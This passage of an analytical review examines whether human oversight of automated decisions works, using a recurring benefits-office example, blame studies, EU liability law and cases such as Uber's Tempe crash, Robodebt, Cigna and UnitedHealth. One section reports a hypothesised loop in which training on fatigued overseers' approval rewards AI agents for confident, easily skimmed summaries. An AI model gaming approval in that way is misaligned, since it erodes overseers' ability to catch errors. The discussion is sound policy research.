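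Another approach is to hide the software's output when it is likely to mislead. The knee study estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 cases would have prevented 41.7 per cent of the misleading events and lost 3.2 per cent of the helpful corrections. Total errors would have fallen only from 290 to 265. The researchers calculated this from existing answers and did not test it on new clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding predictions helps when the human is more accurate than the software and does harm when the software is more accurate. An office would need to know which is more accurate before it could use this method safely.

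Few of the remedies that researchers propose are supported by such numbers. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps earlier reviews, found that they mostly recommend training, transparency or human oversight without compiling evidence that these measures work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. A legislature therefore cannot assume that overseers who succeed at one task will succeed at another.

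### Whether AI agents weaken their overseers

Even a good overseer may get worse over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, already pose this danger. In the benefits office, an agent might collect a claimant's records, write to her employer, calculate her entitlement and draft the decision, asking the caseworker for approval along the way.

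Mitchell and colleagues build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse because they produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can review them. Frequent requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. People who leave the work to an agent also have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question a conclusion, and new staff may never learn to do the work themselves.

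They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signals of human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. Such summaries would make later review even less careful.

The paper argues a position and reports no new experiments, so its case depends on research by others. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. They also cite research in which experienced software developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their other evidence includes developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and findings that people prefer AI models that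 flatter them.

Some of this evidence is only loosely connected to oversight. Brain connectivity during essay writing does not measure how many errors a person would catch in someone else's work. The developers' shortcuts may be risky, but they do not by themselves show that the developers used to check more carefully. Much of the evidence also concerns people who use AI to do their own work. Mitchell and colleagues extend it to people whose job is to check when they write that "oversight degrades the overseer". A caseworker who opens the earnings record for every file may keep practising the relevant skill, while one who only reads an agent's summary probably will not.

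Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they do not establish that people will fail to adapt.

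The Allegheny screeners had learned to assess reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff who joined later would do as well. A county could test this by comparing how the two groups respond to wrong scores. If the later recruits rejected fewer of them, that would be much stronger evidence of lost skill than a study of essay writers.

If Mitchell and colleagues are right, better software and weaker overseers would together make review less likely to reduce errors. Suppose the benefits software improved until only 1 per cent of its proposals were wrong, while the caseworker's detection rate fell from 40 to 20 per cent. Review would then reduce errors only if the caseworker wrongly rejected fewer than about two in every thousand correct proposals.

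An office could check whether this was happening by planting known errors among the proposals, one of the measures Mitchell and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to evaluate staff, and that people may try to do well on the measure instead of serving its purpose. A caseworker who expects planted errors might also start rejecting anything unusual. Planted errors measure only how many wrong proposals the caseworker catches, so the office would also need to recheck a sample of the rejected proposals to see how many were right.

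## Whether the overseer takes the blame for what the system did

A benefits caseworker who reviews a system's decisions initials each one, including the wrong ones they fail to catch. If a claimant loses her home because of one of those errors, the caseworker's name will be the easiest to find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when a system fails. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology.

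Elish wrote about accidents rather than oversight mandates, but the argument extends to them:

1. The overseer is the person nearest to the system when it fails.
2. The overseer has limited control over what the system does.
3. People assign blame according to nearness more than control.
4. An oversight mandate therefore creates people who take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent.

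The mandate puts the overseer near the system, and a caseworker with 2.4 minutes per file clearly has limited control. The claim about how people assign blame is much more open to dispute. It could mean only that people blame overseers at all or, more strongly, that they blame overseers instead of those with more control.

If the office reprimands the caseworker but also compensates the claimant and cuts the caseload, the caseworker has shared the blame, perhaps fairly. If it dismisses the caseworker and gives the same 1,000 files to a replacement, the caseworker has taken the blame in the manager's place. Only the strong version of the claim, in which the overseer takes the blame instead of sharing it, would make a mandate bad for accountability. That version is also part of Ben Green's case against oversight policies.

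### A reactor, an airliner and a radiation machine

In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. They had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe, which workers were trying to clear when the accident began. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error", meaning errors by the operators rather than by managers or designers.

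Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them raised the nose, although lowering it would have ended the stall, and all 228 people on board died. Neither pilot could tell from his control stick what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle became extreme, then sounded again whenever a pilot started to lower the nose. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. French investigators listed several causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

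Aviation rules encourage this focus. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if the pilot then fails. The provider of the benefits software could similarly defend itself by showing that its reject button worked.

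Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. The operators and pilots also made serious mistakes, so they deserved part of the blame.

Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave the dose again. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault.

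Like the Therac-25 accidents, a wrongly stopped benefit comes to light slowly, without dramatic footage of the person at the controls. This should make people less likely to blame the caseworker immediately. But a caseworker might have caught the error by opening the earnings record, whereas the Therac-25 technicians had no way of knowing about the fault.

### How people divide the blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked Americans to judge fictional crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. In the version closest to the caseworker's job, the car drives itself towards the pedestrian and a human supervisor fails to take over. The table covers cases in which nobody steers away. It gives average ratings out of 100, combining blame with causal responsibility, from an experiment with 779 participants.

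| Who controls the car | Human in the car | Car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 76 | 36 |
| Human drives, machine supervises | 73 | 49 |
| Machine drives, human supervises | 70 | 60 |
| Machine alone | 33 | 76 |

Adding a human supervisor to a self-driving car more than doubled the human's blame rating and took 16 points off the rating for the car or its maker. Some reduction makes sense, because two drivers made a mistake instead of one. But in a second experiment, a machine driver scored 68 when another machine supervised it and only 57 when a human did. The human supervisor scored almost the same whether the driver was a machine or another human. The drop in the machine's blame gives some support to the strong version, although the machine still received plenty of blame.

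A human's presence alone did not attract much blame. When a human was driving safely and the machine wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, the human scored 19 for blame and the machine 84. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) likewise found in *Who's to Blame?* that blame depended on which agent had broken a norm, not on whether that agent was human.

An oversight mandate makes the caseworker responsible for stopping the software's errors, so every wrong proposal the caseworker approves counts as the caseworker's failure as well as the software's. People can then blame the caseworker even if they have no bias toward blaming the nearest person.

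They may also allow too little for the overseer's limited control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) told 250 people about a car that drives itself for a long time, then suddenly signals the driver to take over. The driver fails and the car crashes. The driver had been paying attention in some versions, and choosing a podcast or daydreaming in others. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them less or shift blame to the manufacturer. Overall, they rated the driver's responsibility about 55 points higher than the manufacturer's on a 100-point scale.

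This is the most direct evidence that blame does not depend on how much control a person had. However, distraction makes a driver less able to respond, which could reduce blame, and also looks like a failure of duty, which could increase it, so the two effects might have cancelled out. A better test for the caseworker's situation would limit the driver's ability to respond through something the driver could not help, such as a faulty display.

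*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with about 1,800 people, in a setting closer to the benefits office. The experiments described a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not indicate which member had caused it. Participants held a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that employee.

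In one of these experiments, participants' belief that the AI had less autonomy accounted for about 5 points of a 12-point difference. People may therefore be trying to blame whoever had control, but overestimating how much control the human had. Participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members, so the results do not show whether they would have preferred to blame the bank's managers.

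In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding the AI's developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. A claimant who sees only a caseworker's initials may judge that caseworker more harshly than an ombudsman who can question the provider would.

A further complication is that courts cannot hold software at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, and about a third initially gave some to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors to divide the fault without the AI. In 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim rather than the company that deployed it. Much of this came from jurors scaling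 up everyone's share in proportion, but in 27 per cent the user or victim received more than a proportional increase. The study suggests that a claimant could end up with some of the blame, but it does not show how jurors would treat an employee checking the AI's output, because the "user" in these stories was the person who prompted it.

Overseers might not shift responsibility to the technology either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people monitored a simulated autonomous drone while an AI system limited their responses to six, four, two or one. Narrowing their options did not change how responsible they considered the AI or its developer.

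Other research found that people do consider control when they assign responsibility. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, found that people held the human less responsible as a car became more automated, partly because they thought the human had less control. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for driving mistakes, but each driver had sole control of the car.

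The findings are easier to reconcile if people notice a lack of control only when it is obvious. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people shifted responsibility away from a driver who could not override the car. A caseworker has a reject button, so it looks as though they could have prevented the error. The shortage of time and the missing earnings record are much harder for an outsider to see.

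### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator in an emergency, and had deactivated the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Vasquez was looking down and did not look back at the road until about a second before the crash.

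The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. It had also removed the second operator from each car, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019). The investigators described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, a risk that Uber had not adequately recognised.

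Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the backup driver. The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. The county attorney there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. Polk recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, then returned the case to Maricopa County.

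Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a work messaging program while a television show played on her other phone.

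The criminal case clearly supports the weak version. It is less clear that prosecutors punished Vasquez in place of Uber, since Polk did not cite her conduct as a reason to clear the company. Prosecutors might have declined to charge Uber even if the driver's seat had been empty. Vasquez also had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" implies, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. She had more control over this crash than Uber's managers did, although they had more control over how likely such a crash was across all their test cars.

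Uber did face some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Meyer, 2019), and the NTSB published a detailed account of the company's failures.

### Who pays for one wrong benefits decision

Suppose the caseworker wrongly approves a stop to the claimant's housing support, and the claimant's landlord evicts her. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a regulator could penalise the provider for failing to design the system for effective oversight, or the office for giving the caseworker too little support. Article 99 allows fines on providers and deployers of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

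Each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies, so the office might not pay anything. The caseworker would not pay, because they are not a deployer. A self-employed recruiter who used a hiring tool would be both its deployer and its overseer, so regulators could fine them personally.

The GDPR's maximum fine for breaching Article 22 is higher, at €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The regulation leaves fines on public bodies to national law, and Germany generally exempts its authorities. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the CJEU held that a regulator can fine a company without first identifying the individual responsible for the breach, so the regulator would not need to establish which caseworker had approved the file.

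Fines do not compensate the claimant, but she could claim under Article 82 of the GDPR for financial loss and distress caused by a breach. The office would avoid liability only if it proved that it was not in any way responsible for the damage. In *GP v juris* (2024), the CJEU held that a controller cannot do this merely by pointing to a failure by someone acting under its authority, so the office could not avoid liability just by blaming the caseworker.

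The claimant might also sue for negligence under national law. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. In Germany, Article 34 of the constitution normally makes the state liable for an official's breach of duty, but the state can recover the money from an official who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A caseworker who had approved thousands of files without reading them might therefore have to repay the state, although the office's weekly target would help their defence.

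The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if the victim cannot prove carelessness. The manufacturer owes the victim just as much even if a third party, such as the caseworker, also contributed to the harm, which is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. The claimant could not use it to recover her housing support, though she might have a claim if the eviction made her ill.

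Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that somebody's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Even if adopted, it might not have helped the claimant. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a human's decision when the AI had only provided information or advice, and the caseworker's approval could have counted as such a decision.

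These laws mostly hold organisations liable, and none singles out an employed overseer. This is a strong objection to the idea that oversight mandates transfer legal liability to overseers. It limits what follows from Elish's argument but does not refute it, because that argument is about perceptions of blame rather than legal liability.

### Other ways for blame to reach an overseer

An overseer can lose a job, a licence or their liberty without owing the claimant any money. Workplace discipline is probably the greatest risk for a caseworker, but little public evidence shows how often it happens, because employers rarely publish disciplinary records. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that makes recommendations to benefits caseworkers. One participant in the study suggested that caseworkers might feel pressure to agree with Avola, since they could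 have to justify disagreeing in a report to quality assurance staff.

That comment identifies a possible pressure but is not evidence that anyone was punished. It concerns caseworkers who reject the software's advice, but caseworkers could also get into trouble for approving a proposal that turned out to be wrong. The Platform Work Directive protects overseers from dismissal for doing their job, but it does not cover overseers in benefits offices.

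Professional regulators have clearer powers. In *Murphy*, for example, Arizona's medical board was able to review an insurance director's refusal to approve an operation. But that case did not involve software, and it does not show how often boards discipline people who followed a machine's advice.

Criminal negligence cases are better documented, but there are very few of them. Besides Vasquez's, NHPR describes the case of a California driver whose Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what was believed to be the first felony case of its kind. Both cases involved road deaths, for which inattentive drivers faced prosecution long before cars could steer themselves. A caseworker who wrongly stops a payment is much less likely to face criminal charges.

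Public inquiries can name overseers too, but investigators have the time and powers to look beyond them. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island attributed the accident's severity to human failures, but also described systemic problems at the plant. The NTSB put Vasquez's inattention first, but examined Uber's management in detail. Both investigations spread responsibility more widely than the headlines did, which counts against the strong version.

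In 2023, Australia's royal commission on the Robodebt scheme strongly criticised ministers and senior officials. This seems to be good evidence that blame can reach people with more control than the overseer. But Robodebt had removed most of the human checks on individual debts, so there were few overseers to blame. If caseworkers had approved each demand for repayment, ministers and officials could have argued that the caseworkers should have caught the errors.

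## Whether a required overseer shields the organisation

A benefits office can let its caseworker take the blame for wrongly stopping a claimant's benefits and still have to compensate the claimant. Critics of oversight mandates make the more serious charge that the caseworker's presence helps the office avoid being held accountable at all. Green (2022) makes this charge in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after reviewing 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of software in government.

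### What the 41 policies ask for

| Approach | Number | Type of document | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All passed or proposed laws | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | One law, three pieces of guidance, ten documents about controversial risk scores | Allegheny County's assurance that supervisors have full discretion over screening |
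| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Two passed or proposed laws, five pieces of guidance | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

These counts describe Green's collection, not oversight mandates in general, because Green deliberately included manuals and court rulings about risk scores that were already controversial. The collection is also a few years old. Green objected that none of the policies asking for meaningful input defined it, but California and Colorado have since specified what a reviewer must do. Green also warned that any nominal reviewer could exempt a decision from the laws on "solely" automated decisions, but the SCHUFA judgment and the Amsterdam ruling on Uber have made that harder in Europe.

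### From weak oversight to missing accountability

Green's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot reliably catch software's mistakes, even when they have the authority to overrule it.
2. Policymakers and the public nevertheless treat a human's presence as a safeguard.
3. Agencies therefore adopt flawed software that would otherwise face more scrutiny.
4. When the software fails, agency leaders and vendors can blame the person who was using it.
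5. Oversight mandates therefore legitimise flawed software and let agencies and vendors escape accountability.

The claim about people's abilities rests on a large body of research, although Green states it rather strongly. The clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries did better with an AI than either did alone, and Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's call screeners overrode many of their tool's errors. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI was better than the people and raised it elsewhere, so a reviewer may help most when the software is bad. Green would answer that an agency should fix bad software or stop using it.

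Officials' own statements are the evidence that they take comfort from human oversight. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of software that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When the public objected, the service described the software as only a "second opinion" that a human had to review, and Green describes the service as having it both ways.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar assurance. It allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score is pointless if it cannot change a sentence, and that it brings back the problems that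 worried the court if it can. This argument goes a little too far, since a score could reasonably decide a close case without deciding the others. But judicial discretion clearly helped make the use of COMPAS lawful, so human oversight did protect the system from a legal challenge.

That agencies would have rejected the software if they could not have promised human oversight is more of an inference. They might have bought it anyway to save money. The obvious test would be to compare similar agencies with and without an oversight mandate, but nobody has done so.

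Green's main example of leaders escaping blame is the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and noted that a detective and their commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for putting such an unreliable system into use.

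In 2024, two years after Green's article, the city agreed to pay the man, Robert Williams, $300,000 and to restrict arrests that rely on facial recognition. Blaming the detective had deflected criticism from the police department, but it did not save the city from paying. Williams had to sue, and the settlement came more than four years after his arrest.

Green also argues that mandates would weaken leaders' accountability even if human oversight worked well. This is harder to accept. If a caseworker had the time and information to catch nearly every error, it would be fairer to ask them to account for the ones they missed. The office would still be responsible for choosing the software, and a good overseer would not make that responsibility harder to establish.

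### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language about human involvement that puts a system in the best possible light without disclosing its likely drawbacks. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", misleading claims about a company's environmental record. They criticise the phrase "human in the loop" because it suggests a form of control that may not exist. In a remotely operated robot, there is a loop because sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back. When a benefits office stops someone's payment, nothing normally returns to the earnings database that supplied the information.

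They recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the description likely to be humanwashing. This is a good question to put to a vendor but a poor test of dishonesty, because an office may have a careful caseworker whose effect it has not measured. A much clearer case of humanwashing would be an office that tells claimants a caseworker considers every file while giving that caseworker 1,000 files a week. That claim would be false or at least misleading, and a court could examine it.

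### Three government benefits schemes

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, human review gave families little protection. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and often demanded that they repay all their benefits over small mistakes. It used software to score applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring to officials for a manual check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why a score was high. They could examine the application, but could not tell whether the software had flagged it for a good reason.

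The tax authority gained little from being able to say that its officials, not its software, had made the decisions, because investigators were asking broader questions. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised ministers, officials, parliament itself and the administrative courts, which had accepted the harsh repayment rules for years. The government resigned in January 2021. That December, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, a violation whether or not a human had reviewed the applications. The state also promised affected parents at least €30,000 each.

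These investigations followed years of work by journalists and a few members of parliament. A legal adviser inside the tax authority had warned in 2017 that it was treating parents unlawfully, but managers did not act. She had the knowledge an overseer needs but lacked the power to stop the scheme.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could hardly cite human review to defend the fraud accusations that its MIDAS system made without it. Review was a poor defence of the other accusations too, since 44 per cent of the reviewed accusations were wrong, compared with 93 per cent of the automated ones. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

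Michigan's commitment to involve a human in every fraud determination was partly a remedy for this failure. It should prevent some wrongful accusations, but it also gives the agency a reviewer to point to next time. Anyone the agency wrongly accuses can no longer object simply that nobody looked at the case, and may have to show that the reviewer did not consider it properly.

Australia's Robodebt scheme had few human reviewers who could shield the government from blame, but the government still avoided answering for the scheme as a whole for about three years. From 2017, some people persuaded a tribunal that averaging their annual income did not prove they owed money. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions, so each one cancelled one person's debt without stopping the scheme. Independent reviewers with real power over individual cases were not enough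 to make the department answer for its policy.

That took the Federal Court case and, later, the royal commission. Besides the refunds, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025. The money came from public funds rather than from the people who had designed or approved the scheme.

### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

Two disputes about American health insurers are closer to the benefits office example, because doctors formally made or approved the denials. Cigna uses a system called PxDx to check whether a procedure fits the patient's diagnosis. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the caseworker could clear a week's 1,000 proposals in 20 minutes.

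A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to submit fifty denials. This suggests that even an overseer who contributes nothing to a decision can be a witness to how the organisation made it. Fully automated software leaves records, but there is no employee who can tell a journalist that nobody read the files. Neither side of the argument has emphasised this use of overseers much.

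Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors denied thousands of claims en masse without meaningful medical review. In its answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions broke the federal law on employee benefits and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. According to Courthouse News, some patients could claim that Cigna had breached its duty to members and competed unfairly, because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. But Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that none of the six patients had alleged enough facts to claim the denied benefits, although the judge allowed them to try again. The patients had a stronger case against the way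 Cigna reviewed their claims than against its decisions to deny them.

Three of the six plaintiffs also lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna had introduced a statement from one of its doctors on this point. Showing standing is a serious difficulty for anyone challenging a sham review, because the company knows which system handled a claim and the patient usually does not.

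The case is still far from a verdict. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the two remaining named patients ask to represent a wider class by 29 October, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. A parallel case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

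### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued it for refusing to pay for care after a hospital stay. They allege that the company used nH Predict, software that estimates a patient's needs from the records of similar patients, in place of doctors, and that staff had to follow its "rigid criteria" or risk losing their jobs. The health news outlet STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length the software projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

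UnitedHealth's main answer is that humans make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. Only the company's roughly 122 medical directors can deny care on medical grounds. The memorandum says the directors assess each patient individually under Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict.

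Even if all this is true, the software could still influence who loses care. The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay in a nursing facility, although the coordinators are responsible for the final schedule. A patient who the software predicts will recover quickly might therefore face a review, and a possible denial, sooner than someone else, even if the doctor decides the case honestly and never sees the software's estimate.

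UnitedHealth's insurance documents told patients that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota held in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that patients could sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. The court would only have to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it had promised.

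The judge let two of the patients' claims proceed because of a sentence in the company's own paperwork, and dismissed the other five. Three of those five relied on state laws that require insurers to evaluate insurance claims reasonably. Federal Medicare rules blocked these three because they govern how these insurers make decisions and displace state law on the same subject.

Patients normally have to complete a four-stage appeal before they can sue, and none of the patients suing UnitedHealth had done so. They alleged that the company sent new denials to people who won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage. If so, UnitedHealth could keep granting individual reviews while preventing any case from reaching a court. The judge had to assume at this point in the lawsuit that the allegations were true, and let the patients sue without finishing their appeals.

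### When a promise of human review creates liability

These lawsuits give defenders of oversight mandates a good reply to Green. A company that says a human decides makes a claim that others can disprove. If the human did not really decide, the claim becomes evidence against the company instead of protecting it. A mandate could make this more common by requiring organisations to provide a human review and stopping them from deleting the promise when it becomes inconvenient.

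The UnitedHealth case also shows how such a claim can open up an organisation's records. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the court told the company to produce documents on:

- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions;
- how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it;
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors;
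- government investigations into its use of AI in decisions about care after hospital.

The evidence on pay and discipline could be especially useful because it may show whether staff were free to disagree with the software. The documents go back to 2017, so the patients can also compare the company's practices before and after it started using nH Predict in 2019. The court cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the change. But the company does not have to hand over the software's source code, rules or data, so the patients may learn much less about the software's errors than about the people in the process.

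The reply to Green has not yet succeeded in practice. After three years, no court has decided whether UnitedHealth's doctors really made the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), from September, denies liability, lists 23 numbered defences and reserves the right to add more. One defence is that the patients' own negligence or fault may have contributed to their injuries. None blames the company's medical directors, because the company needs them to show that it kept its promise. It uses them as a shield differently from the Detroit police chief, who blamed subordinates for a failure.

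The court had not allowed the case to proceed as a class action by then. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had reset the deadlines for the class certification stage, giving the patients until 14 September to disclose their experts.

A broken promise of human review may also lead to compensation that has little to do with the patient's lost care. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers propose two ways to calculate damages, one of which is based on their argument that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the promised review process. This method could compensate even someone whose denial was medically correct, but the overpayment might be far smaller than the cost of a month in a nursing home.

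The reply works best against dishonesty. Suppose the benefits office openly tells claimants that one caseworker reviews 1,000 proposals a week and will probably miss many errors. A claimant who loses her housing support cannot sue the office for making a false claim, because it made none. She needs a law that sets a standard for the review and lets her enforce it. California's Senate Bill 1120 sets such a standard for some insurers, but the Minnesota ruling suggests that federal law could displace a similar state rule for Medicare Advantage plans. A mandate that requires only a human's approval would help her even less, because an approval given in 1.2 seconds might satisfy it.

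### Who answered in each case

| Case | Human step | Who took the blame | Who paid | What forced an answer | Did the human step protect the organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit facial recognition | Police investigated the match | Detective and commanding officer | City | Lawsuit | From some criticism, but not from paying |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials checked high-risk applications | Ministers, officials, parliament and courts | State | Journalists, members of parliament, an inquiry and the data protection authority | No |
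| Michigan's MIDAS | Staff took part in some accusations | Agency | State | Audit and lawsuits | No |
| Robodebt | Mostly removed | Ministers and senior officials | State | Federal Court and royal commission | There was little to rely on |
| Cigna | Doctors signed denials | Company | No court award yet | Journalists and lawsuits | Undecided |
| UnitedHealth | Doctors issued denials, according to the company | Company | No court award yet | Journalists, a Senate investigation and a lawsuit | Main defence, still undecided |

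In all four cases that led to payments, a public body paid regardless of any human involvement in the decisions. This counts against the strongest reading of Green's conclusion, that mandates let organisations escape accountability altogether. But it took journalists, courts, auditors and inquiries to hold the organisations to account, usually years after the harm. The people who reviewed individual decisions mostly served as evidence for one side or the other.

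However, these cases are a biased sample, because they became well known through exposure by a journalist, court or inquiry. If a human reviewer had shielded an organisation completely, the people affected might have assumed that someone had considered their cases properly, and there would be no scandal to list in the table.

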